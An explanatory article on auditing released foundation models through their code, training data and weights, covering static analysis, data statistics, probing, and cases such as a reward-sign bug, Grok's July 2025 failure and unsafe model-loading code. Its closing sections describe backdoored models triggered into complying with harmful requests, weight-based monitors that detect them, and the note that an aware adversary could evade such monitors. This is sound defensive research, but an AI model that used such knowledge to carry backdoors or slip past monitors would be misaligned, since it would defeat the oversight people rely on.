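# Examining a released foundation model through its code, training data and weights

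## What do analysts receive, and what are the three methods?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that has learned from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The best-known ones are large language models such as GPT-4, which produce text in response to text. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes making one in two phases. The model first learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and additional training then steers it towards answers that people rate highly. Its behaviour arises from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts bit by bit. Nobody writes that behaviour down as rules, so there is no specification that shows how the model treats a particular question or group of people.

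Many outsiders can examine a model only by sending it questions, but some developers share the source code, the training data and the weights, either with everyone or with a small team of analysts. Analysts with this access can read the code and inspect the weights without running anything (static analysis), count what is in the data (statistical analysis), and run the model on inputs they choose (direct probing). Each method examines something produced at a particular step in making the model.

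### From corpus to deployed model

Developers start by collecting text such as web pages, program code and academic papers. They remove duplicates and low-quality pages, then decide how much of each source to keep. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did this for its Olmo 3 family of language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the data pool, about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text, from the data mix, the roughly 6 trillion tokens assembled for pretraining. A mix can repeat some documents and leave others out. An analyst who receives only the pool therefore knows what text the developer had available, but may be wrong about how often a given document appeared in training.

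Next comes pretraining, where the model learns to predict the text of the mix token by token. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more that its developers chose to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the length of text it can handle. Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers; in preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; in reinforcement learning, it receives rewards, for instance when a program confirms that its solution is correct. Every stage has its own dataset and settings, leaves logs, and ends with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight "Think" version took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the checkpoint,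 on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. At 2 dollars per processor-hour, they put the cost at 2.75 million dollars, which few teams of analysts could spend to repeat the training.

In deployment, users interact with the final weights through a product. The developer's software wraps each user's message in a template and usually places a system prompt before it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. Filters may screen inputs and outputs.

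"The source code" can mean four things. Data-processing code collects, filters and mixes the corpus. Training code defines the model's architecture and objective, and updates the weights. Inference code loads the finished weights and turns a prompt into an output. Deployment code is whatever surrounds the inference code in the product, including the system prompt. (Many releases also include evaluation code, which the developer used to test the model.) Readers can't judge a claim to have reviewed a model's source code without knowing which of these the reviewers had.

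A small piece of inference code can have a large effect on a model's results. Apertus is a model family from a Swiss collaboration led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Its latest version has an optional "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that this mode is a flag in the chat template and uses the same weights. Switching it on raises the smaller model's results in mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points.

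### One sentence through the model

When someone enters the unfinished sentence "The nurse said that", a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, probably four, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The first Apertus had a vocabulary of 131,072 entries. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the lists with its weights to produce new lists. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights are the same for every sentence, but "The pilot said that" would produce different activations.

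At the end the model has a score $z_i$ for every entry $i$ in the vocabulary, and it converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.50 and "he" 0.20. Their log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of these figures, −0.69 and −1.61. Logarithms are convenient because the log-probability of a longer passage is the sum over its tokens, and a difference between two log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. The difference of 0.92 here means that "she" is 2.5 times as likely as "he". An ordinary chat service returns only the word that its software picked from this distribution, so an analyst would have to send the same prompt many times to estimate what the log-probability gives directly.

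Gradients belong to training. If the training text happens to continue with "he", the model's loss on that token is $L = -\ln 0.20 = 1.61$. The gradient is a list of derivatives $\partial L/\partial w$, one for each weight $w$, and each derivative measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. In the simplest version, the training code then moves every weight a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss,

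$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

and "he" becomes a little more probable after this sentence and after others like it. Pretraining consists of this step over trillions of tokens. Analysts who hold the weights can compute gradients as well, for example to find the words in a prompt that most affect a given output.

### The three methods

Static analysis means examining source code or weights without running the program or the model. An analyst can read the filters, the training objective or the system prompt in the code. The analyst treats weights as a very large table of numbers and may, for instance, compare two checkpoints to see where they differ. A code review can establish only so much about the model's behaviour, because code records the procedure that produced the weights and contains very little of what the model learned from its corpus.

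Statistical analysis of the training data means counting and estimating quantities such as the share of text in each language, the number of documents from one website, and how often "she" rather than "he" follows a mention of a nurse. Corpora of several trillion tokens are expensive to scan in full, so teams often work from a sample and should report a margin of error.

Direct probing means running the model on chosen inputs and measuring the result, and it can be behavioural or internal. Behavioural probing measures outputs, including log-probabilities and how the outputs change after analysts fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset of their own). Internal probing measures or changes activations. In the nurse example, a behavioural probe compares −0.69 with −1.61. An internal probe could train a simple classifier to predict an expected gender from the activations at the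 word "nurse", or it could alter those activations and check whether "she" is still the more probable word.

Analysts can observe the model's behaviour only by probing it directly. The code and training data can give them good reason to expect a behaviour, and can help explain one that probing has found.

### Three things called bias

Statisticians, data scientists and critics of AI each mean something different by "bias", and a team examining a model's code, training data and weights will encounter all three meanings.

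In statistics, the bias of an estimate $\hat\theta$ of a true quantity $\theta$ is $E[\hat\theta] - \theta$, the amount by which the estimate misses on average. If the first files of a corpus all come from English-language websites, an analyst who samples only those files will underestimate the corpus's share of German text. A larger sample of the same files will not help, because the error comes from how the analyst measures the corpus.

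Data skew is an uneven pattern in the corpus, such as "she" following "nurse" four times as often as "he" does. A careful analyst can measure it with hardly any estimation error.

Model bias is a systematic difference in the model's outputs between groups or viewpoints, such as a consistently higher probability for "she" after "nurse" and for "he" after "surgeon". Data skew is one possible cause of it. Post-training can weaken the effect of a skew or add a new bias, so a count over the pretraining corpus does not settle how the finished model behaves. (Anyone who opens a file of weights may also find entries labelled "bias". These are constants that a layer adds in its arithmetic and have nothing to do with fairness.)

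### Kinds of access

Auditors describe their access to a system in terms from software testing, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines for AI. Black-box access lets a user design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities from which the system samples its words. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers built and deploy the system: source code, training data, documentation, settings, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations.

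Outside-the-box access is a separate dimension from the other three kinds. Someone with only a model's weights has white-box access but cannot examine the training documents, and a regulator can hold the complete training records without having a model to query. Casper and colleagues mark both limits in their summary of which technique needs which access. Source code, training data and weights together therefore give analysts white-box access and much of outside-the-box access, though they may still lack the results of the developer's own tests or any knowledge of how people use the product. Outside-the-box access also varies in depth, from a short model card (a summary sheet about a model) to full training records.

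The three methods do not match these access categories one to one. Behavioural probing needs only black-box access to study outputs, but grey-box access to see log-probabilities and normally white-box access to fine-tune the model. Internal probing needs activations. Developers who worry about leaks can instead offer what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Auditors can then run any process they like on the system, but only indirectly, and they cannot copy the weights. Casper and colleagues say this still allows every technique in the white-box list except copying the weights. They argue that white-box and outside-the-box access together allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone.

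### What developers release

The term "open-source" usually covers less in AI than in ordinary software. Seger and colleagues note that it typically refers to a model's architecture and weights. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) is stricter, reserving "open source" for a release of the whole production workflow, including code and training data, and using "open weights" for other releases. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, makes the same distinction between "downloadable" systems, whose developers withhold components such as the training data, and "fully open" ones.

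Analysts of the best-known open models get only the weights. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 disclosure requirements about pretraining. None of the 27 releases in their open-weight group, which includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, met the requirement for training code or the one for replicable data. All 14 releases in the open-source group met both. The split is this clean partly because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data to sort the releases. Their sample may also favour well-documented models, because they required a technical report in nearly every case. This suggests that weights-only releases are, if anything, more common than 27 in 41.

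Developers have continued to publish weights for newer models. Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A week earlier, the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4, which has about one trillion weights. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that users may run the model on their own hardware and train it further, but need a separate licence to sell it as a hosted service. Mistral had opened a preview through its own interface on 6 October, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights. Test results from the preview may therefore not hold for the weights analysts can now download.

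Olmo 3 is the clearest example of the fuller kind of release. Ettinger and colleagues list the weights at the end of every stage, intermediate checkpoints, the data pools and the mixes actually used, the post-training datasets, training logs, and separate code for data processing, pretraining, post-training and evaluation. The first model in the series came with more than 500 checkpoints and, as *OLMo* (2024) describes, tools that show which training data the model had seen at each step. Ai2 has since added Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-weight family that it also describes as fully open (Ai2, 2026).

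Xu and colleagues list the materials released for Apertus 1.5: checkpoints from each post-training stage, the training and evaluation code, the fine-tuning and preference data, and a public inventory of all training datasets with versions and licences. They also publish a charter of principles for the model's behaviour. Apertus 1.5 continues from the weights of Apertus 1.0, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a study of its data has to cover both releases. The weights are behind a gated download that records the user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. By Solaiman's definition, a fully open system cannot be gated, so Apertus 1.5 is not fully open, although the release includes all the materials that the three methods need. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar release for a model trained on AMD processors, with checkpoints from every major stage, training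 code, configurations and data mixtures.

Some releases fall in between. Soofi S, a German and English model, was trained mostly on openly available text and partly on a commercially licensed corpus. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) promises code, weights and the exact amount of data from each source. It also notes that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI allows training data that developers document but cannot share. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA published the model's checkpoints and several named datasets, including 173 billion tokens of code. Fine-tuning data is often public when the pretraining data is not, so the European Open Source AI Index, a public database of model releases, rates the two separately (Blankvoort, *Assessing data transparency*, 2026).

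Even when a release is complete, analysts have to count what is in the corpus themselves. None of the 14 open-source releases that Islam and Zaman examined met the requirement to document the languages in its corpus, and only three met the requirement to document subject domains. The table below pairs each artefact with a method and the kind of statement it could support, using invented examples.

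| Artefact | Method | Kind of statement it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Data-processing code | Static analysis | What the pipeline keeps, drops or repeats: "This filter removes every page that contains a word from this list." |
| Training code and settings | Static analysis | What the procedure rewards: "The reward includes a penalty for long answers." |
| Inference and deployment code | Static analysis | What surrounds the model in use: "The system prompt forbids medical advice." |
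| Weights, as a file | Static analysis | Structure, and differences between files: "These two checkpoints differ only in their last ten layers." |
| Training data | Statistical analysis | Data skew: "After 'nurse', 'she' is four times as frequent as 'he'." |
| Weights, with the model running | Behavioural probing | Model bias on the inputs tested: "Across 500 prompts about nurses, the model favours 'she'." |
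| Weights, with activations recorded or altered | Internal probing | What the model computes on the way to an output: "A simple classifier can read the expected gender from layer 12." |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Behavioural or internal probing | When a behaviour appeared: "The preference for 'she' was present before post-training." |

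## What can reading the source code reveal?

The code that makes and serves a foundation model is ordinary software, so analysts can examine it with methods programmers have used for decades. How much they learn about a behaviour depends on how much of that behaviour programmers wrote into the code.

### How static analysis of code works

Consider an invented piece of deployment code for a chatbot that replies to posts on a social network:

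```python
def build_prompt(post):
    rules = read_file("rules.txt")
    if settings["legacy_tone"]:
        rules = rules + read_file("old_rules.txt")
    return rules + post
```

A reviewer who reads this function line by line will notice that it can add a second file of instructions to the first. Manual review needs no tools, but it is slow. Pattern matching automates part of the search by scanning the code for expressions of a given form, such as every call to `read_file` or every command that executes text as a program. It can scan thousands of files quickly, but it finds only the patterns someone thought to describe.

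A call graph shows which functions can call which others. Large codebases accumulate scripts that nothing uses any more, and an analyst can use the graph to exclude them. If no chain of calls leads from the bot's reply function to `build_prompt`, the old instructions can't reach a user by this route. Data-flow analysis follows a value from its source to its use. Here it would trace the text of `old_rules.txt` into the variable `rules`, through the `return` line and into the model's input.

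None of these methods can show from the function alone whether `legacy_tone` is on, because the setting is stored elsewhere. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law-review article by computer scientists and legal scholars, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that inspecting source code is a very limited way to predict what a program will do, even for experts. Static methods alone leave out the program's environment, and the same line can mean something radically different under another version of the software the program relies on. Experts also miss errors. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a security flaw that exposed most internet users and went unnoticed for two years, even though it came from a common programming error in code anyone could read. Commercial tools built to find this class of error missed it because its structure differed slightly from what they checked for.

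### What each kind of code can show

Data-processing code contains the rules developers used to choose the corpus. A reader can see that a filter drops every page containing a word from a blocklist, or that the pipeline repeats one source four times. Finding out how much text the blocklist removes, and whose, requires a count over the corpus. Some pipelines also use a small trained model to score pages for quality. The code then shows the threshold, say 0.7, but not which pages score above it.

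Training code settles which tokens the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually want the model to learn to write answers without also learning to write the users' questions. The code therefore multiplies the loss on each token by a mask $m_t$, which is 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 elsewhere:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it. The mask can be wrong at just one position. If it leaves out the marker at the end of each answer, for example, the model isn't trained to stop. A reviewer can find this error in a few lines of code, but someone who only saw the model ramble would have to consider many possible causes.

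In reinforcement learning, the reward code often combines explicit rules with learned scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained models to summarise articles. They gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens. A reward model, a network trained on human judgements of earlier outputs, scored the other summaries. Someone reading the code could predict the line breaks, but would need the judgements or the reward model to predict anything about the content.

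Inference code contains the sampling settings, and changing one of them can change the size of the bias that users see even though the weights stay the same. The most common setting is the temperature $T$. The software divides each score $z_i$ by $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities. In the earlier example, "she" was 2.5 times as likely as "he" after "The nurse said that". At temperature $T$ the ratio becomes $2.5^{1/T}$, which is 6.25 when $T$ is 0.5. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the software always picks the most probable token, so the product would never continue this sentence with "he".

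Deployment code is often the easiest to understand, because system prompts are written in plain language. An output filter may be a list of banned phrases, or a classifier with a threshold above which the software replaces the answer. A reader who finds a filter learns that some refusals come from it and would disappear if someone ran the weights without it. Finding an instruction in the system prompt doesn't establish that the model follows it.

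### When code decided the behaviour

Ziegler and colleagues also report what happened when their own reward code was wrong. They were training a model to continue texts with positive sentiment, and the usual reward for a continuation $y$ of a text $x$ in this kind of training is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability of the continuation under the model in training, and $\rho$ is its probability under the original model. The term with $\beta$, called the KL penalty, keeps the output close to natural language. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of $R$ would normally lead to gibberish, since the model would then gain by moving away from natural language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty too, so in effect the code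 maximised $-r - \beta \ln(\pi/\rho)$, and the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The instructions for the human raters told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep during the run and noticed only when training had finished.

A careful reader could have caught this bug, and so could a simple test that computes the reward for one text that people liked and one that they disliked, and checks which is higher. The reader could not have predicted the explicit text from the code, because the instruction that led to it was in the guidance for raters. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving every rater a way to stop a training process that has gone wrong, similar to the cord that stops a Toyota assembly line.

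Elon Musk's company xAI attributed the July 2025 failure of its chatbot, Grok, to deployment code. Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, had posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to "an upstream code path" late on 7 July had reactivated a set of deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. According to Dataconomy (2025), the instructions included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". Wccftech reproduces xAI's further statement that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

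If this account is right, a reviewer with the complete deployment code could have found the old instructions before the update went live by tracing all the text that reaches the model, as in the invented function above. The published system prompt alone would not have revealed them, because they entered by another path. Even a reviewer who had found the instructions would have found it hard to foresee the posts, because "Tell it like it is" looks fairly harmless. Reviewers would have had to run the model on real posts to see the result.

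The upstream update may not have been the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". She thinks Grok's training probably played a role too. The instruction change and the upstream update came within days of each other, and outsiders without the code and the model can't separate their effects.

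Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* in September 2025, after users had complained for weeks about worse answers from its Claude models. The company attributed the decline to three overlapping bugs in the software that serves the models. A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 16% of them in the worst hour, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration on another group of servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. Finally, a change to the code that selects the next token exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chip. As a result, the operation that picks out the most probable tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones.

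A reviewer might have caught the routing error and the misconfiguration, but only with access to the server settings as well as the code. A reviewer who read only Anthropic's own code would probably have missed the compiler fault and found nothing wrong with the change. The fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, so they had to run the software to find it.

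### What automated tools find

Tools can check far more code than people can read, and two studies indicate how reliable they are. The older study, *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022), covers small machine-learning scripts from before the current generation of models. Data leakage means that information from the test data gets into training, so the test overstates the model's accuracy. Yang and colleagues demonstrate it with a script that generates random numbers and random labels, on which no model can do better than chance. The script picks the 25 most predictive columns using all the rows, then splits the rows into training and test data. The measured accuracy is 0.76, but the true accuracy is about 0.5.

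Their tool uses data-flow analysis. It marks each operation on a dataset as either one that treats every row separately, such as filling in a missing value, or one that combines rows, such as taking an average. If training data depends on a combination that included test rows, the tool reports a leak. It also reports test rows used directly for training, and test data used repeatedly to choose between models. To measure its accuracy, the researchers hand-labelled 100 notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). The tool ran on 94 of them and reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real. It missed 19 others, six of them because the notebooks used libraries it did not support.

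The tool reported leakage in 29.6% of 107,603 notebooks from GitHub. The true share may well have been higher, because the tool missed about a third of the leaks in the sample, and 40 of the 100 hand-labelled notebooks contained at least one. The tool may also have overcounted, since a notebook's author may have kept independent test data elsewhere. The method is of limited help for foundation models, where leakage often means that test questions are in a web corpus. Analysing the variables in a script will not find those questions, and the code can show only whether the pipeline tries to remove them.

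Loading a released model can execute code on the analyst's own computer. Some weight files use Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary commands when a program opens the file. The safetensors format prevents this by storing only the numbers and a short header. Models with an unusual architecture also come with Python files, which run with the user's full privileges once the user enables `trust_remote_code`. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined such code on five model-sharing platforms. They found custom loading code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, the largest platform, and in around 45,000 repositories across all five.

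The team first built a call graph from the files where loading begins, and kept only the code that loading could reach. This reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009. It then ran four tools on what remained, with these results for Hugging Face:

| Tool | How it searches | Repositories flagged | Most frequent finding (share of the tool's findings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Looks for risky calls in the code's syntax tree | 2,824 (7.7%) | An `assert` statement (78%) |
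| Semgrep | Matches patterns in the code | 1,691 (4.6%) | NumPy used in PyTorch code (42%), followed by pickle in PyTorch code (34%) |
| CodeQL | Queries a database of the program's elements and data flows | 1,894 (5.2%) | A possible timing attack on a secret (98%) |
| YARA | Searches for known signatures of text or bytes | 2,562 (7.0%) | The signature of a 3D graphics format (83%) |

Many of these findings look harmless. An `assert` statement is a routine check that stops a program when something is wrong, and a 3D graphics format isn't malware. Siddiq and colleagues did not measure how many alarms were false. They cite earlier work that put Bandit's precision at 90.79%, but a tool can correctly detect a pattern that poses no danger. They conclude that the YARA matches mostly indicate file formats and checks of the computing environment, without clear evidence of malware. Semgrep's findings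 are more worrying because the most common weakness it identified was unsafe loading of data, a known way to attack a user.

Siddiq and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds on the exposure. A Python program can choose which module to import, or generate new code, while it runs, and a call graph built without running the program may miss those paths. This reasoning applies to the amount of code that loading can execute, but not to the number of dangerous repositories, which false alarms could inflate. None of the five platforms fully isolates custom code during loading, so analysts should read that code first and then load the model on a separate machine.

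### Code without weights or data

X has published the code that chooses posts for its users' feeds more than once. In March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, it put much of its recommendation code on GitHub. In that system a neural network with about 48 million weights estimated the probability $p_a$ that a user would take each possible action $a$ on a post, and the code added the estimates up:

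$$\text{score} = \sum_a c_a\, p_a$$

The documentation listed the coefficients $c_a$, including 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for reporting the post. Readers could work out that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like with the same predicted probability. But Twitter withheld the trained network, its training data, the advertising code and some code that it considered sensitive for safety reasons. Without the network, outsiders could not calculate $p_a$ for any post, so the release did not show whether the feed favoured, for example, one party's politicians.

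In January 2026 X published the code of a successor, built around a neural network adapted from xAI's Grok. According to the documentation, the developers had removed the hand-written features that described posts and users, and now relied on the network to learn what is relevant from each user's past activity. The score is still a weighted sum, but this time the release omitted the values of the coefficients, the trained production model and its data. Readers could see which actions affect the score but not by how much, and they didn't have the weights, which now contained much of what programmers had once specified by hand.

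### Is disclosed code necessary, or sufficient?

In their work on automated decisions such as tax audits, credit offers and the US visa lottery, Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They also reject the view that transparency will make such systems accountable.

Reading the source code can be unnecessary because cryptography offers another way to check how a rule was applied. Before an agency knows whose cases will come up, it can publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule, which works like a sealed envelope. Later it can prove that it applied that rule to each case without revealing the rule. This establishes what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that everyone was subject to the same rule, though the rule may still be a bad one.

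Kroll and colleagues give several reasons why disclosing source code is not enough. People may doubt that the disclosed code is the code that was run, a problem that also arises for released models. If a process involves random choices, an official could repeat it until the preferred result appears, and the code would look the same. If a system keeps changing, the disclosed code may be out of date before anyone has read it. In machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it derived from its data. Kroll and colleagues also worry that tax cheats could exploit a public rule, but this objection has less force when a developer shares code in confidence with a small team. Such a team may also have the data and weights, which answer part of the machine-learning objection.

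Kroll and colleagues add a mathematical limit. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program `halts(P, x)` could decide this, someone could write a program D that takes a program P, computes `halts(P, P)`, and runs forever if the answer is yes but stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own code as input, it runs forever if `halts(D, D)` returns yes and stops if it returns no. The answer is wrong either way, so `halts` can't exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

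The theorem rules out only a single procedure that always finishes and gives the right answer for every program. Programmers can still prove things about particular programs. Someone could prove, for example, that a short blocklist filter removes every page containing a listed word, and Kroll and colleagues note that researchers have verified entire operating systems. A general tool is also possible if it may sometimes raise a false alarm or return "unknown".

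The obstacle to certifying a language model is the number of possible inputs, not the theorem. Services limit the length of inputs and outputs, so every run ends and the number of possible inputs is finite. In principle someone could try them all, but the first Apertus model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which allows about $10^{512}$ different prompts of just 100 tokens.

### Why learned behaviour is not in the code

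In conventional software, static analysis can reduce the inputs an analyst needs to test to a manageable number. Kroll and colleagues explain that if the code shows that a program treats a whole class of inputs identically, an analyst can test one of them and infer the rest. A loan program that branches at an income of 30,000 dollars may need only a few tests around that figure. This also works for the filters and routing rules around a language model, but not for the model itself, because the inference code has no branch for nurses or politics. It applies the same multiplications and additions to every prompt, so differences between answers come from the prompt and the weights. The training code doesn't mention nurses either, and would run just as well on text about other subjects.

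The summarisation experiment by Ziegler and colleagues shows that a model can behave in ways no programmer specified. Their models had no component for copying text, and the reward code had no rule favouring it. Yet after training on 60,000 human judgements, the models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The researchers think this happened because copied sentences are usually accurate, and because the raters, who were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, may have used copying as a quick check for accuracy. When the team applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a model that had first learned from human-written summaries, the figures were 6% and 30%.

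## What can be learned from the weights without running the model?

The copying that Ziegler and colleagues observed was not in their code, so it must have been in the weights. Weights are harder to read than code because individual numbers have no labels explaining what they do. Analysts therefore look for patterns across many weights at once. They can compare the weights with those of an earlier version of the model, train a classifier to recognise models that someone has tampered with, or calculate limits on what the network can output.

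### Comparing a model with its base version

Most chat models started as a base model that had only learned to predict text. If the developer has published both versions, an analyst can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Where $\Delta W$ is zero, fine-tuning changed nothing. Usually it is non-zero almost everywhere, and a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. Singular value decomposition (SVD) sorts such a change into simple parts, the largest first:

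$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to one pattern in the layer's input, the direction $v_i$, and pushes the layer's output in one direction, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the push. Here is an invented change to a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.80 \\ -0.04 & 0.03 \end{pmatrix} = 1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + 0.05 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

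All four weights changed, but the first part accounts for nearly all of the change. Fine-tuning made this layer raise its first output when the input resembles (0.6, 0.8).

The way training updates a matrix gives us reason to expect the largest parts to reflect what the model learned. When a layer receives the input $a$, one training step changes its matrix by a multiple of $g a^\top$, where $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) note in *Watch the Weights* that if the layer received the same input at every step, these changes would add up to a single part whose right singular vector points along that input. Real fine-tuning uses many different examples, but this idealised case suggests that a pattern common to many of them should produce a large singular value.

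Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed two matrices in each layer and kept the 20 leading output directions from each. This step needs only the two sets of weights. The directions have no labels, so they had to run the model to find out what the directions meant. They passed a million conversations through three fine-tuned models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and recorded how closely the activations lined up with each direction. Another language model then summarised the ten conversations with the highest alignment and the ten with the lowest. A behaviour that never occurs in the conversations can't show up in these summaries.

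The summaries pointed to some habits that Zhong and Raghunathan could then test. Qwen had 26 directions related to emojis, Llama had two and OLMo had one. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of directions correctly singled out Qwen but did not predict the order of the other two. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which few people would have thought to look for.

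OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the directions with a sample of it. They found the Midjourney examples, which made up about 0.1% of the data. Political content made up between 1.74% and 3.74%, yet none of the directions matched their search for political terms. They suggest that the presence of data may not be enough to change behaviour, and point out that OLMo remained poor at mathematics despite many mathematical examples. The method may also have missed something. Either way, a missing direction doesn't show that the topic was missing from the data.

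The same directions can be used to monitor the model while it is in use. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In these models, the behaviour was complying with harmful requests. The monitor records the highest and lowest alignment with each direction over ordinary conversations, and flags any input that falls outside this range. After $n-1$ ordinary inputs, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$, as long as the ordinary inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

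In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the conversations that contained a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged 66.67%, although Zhong and Raghunathan give the 93% to 100% range for all nine. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the monitor flagged 69.70%, so word choice probably doesn't fully explain the lower rate.

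Results also varied among models that developers had trained to forget a subject. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget him, but only 36.21% of conversations about hazardous biology and computer security in a model trained to forget those subjects. The researchers restored 76.92% of the second model's original score on the biology test by intervening on its activations, so much of the knowledge was evidently still there.

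All of this depends on having the right base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. They also acknowledge that someone who knew about the method could evade it.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of methods that use weights to identify behaviour learned from data the auditor never sees. Besides *Watch the Weights*, the group includes 2026 papers by Goel and colleagues, Shenoy and colleagues (*Introspection adapters*) and De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*LoRAcles*). Shenoy and colleagues train language models to report the behaviours they have learned, so an analyst has to run the model to get the report. De Schamphelaere and colleagues aim to interpret weights at scale through self-supervised training, which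 doesn't need human-labelled examples. Such methods could be valuable because, as Ye and colleagues show, ordinary-looking fine-tuning data can change a model in ways that people reading the data don't expect.

### Classifying whole models

Analysts who don't have a base model can still check whether the weights resemble those of models with a known defect. The largest test of this idea was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that the programme's test team generated 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The models ranged from networks of a few layers, for tasks such as detecting malware, to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

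The programme ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model. In each round the US standards institute NIST published some models with labels and kept others on its own servers. Research teams used the labelled models to build a detector, a program that had to give the probability that a model contained a backdoor. They submitted it to NIST, which ran it offline on each of the hidden models. The teams never saw these models, so they couldn't inspect them by hand.

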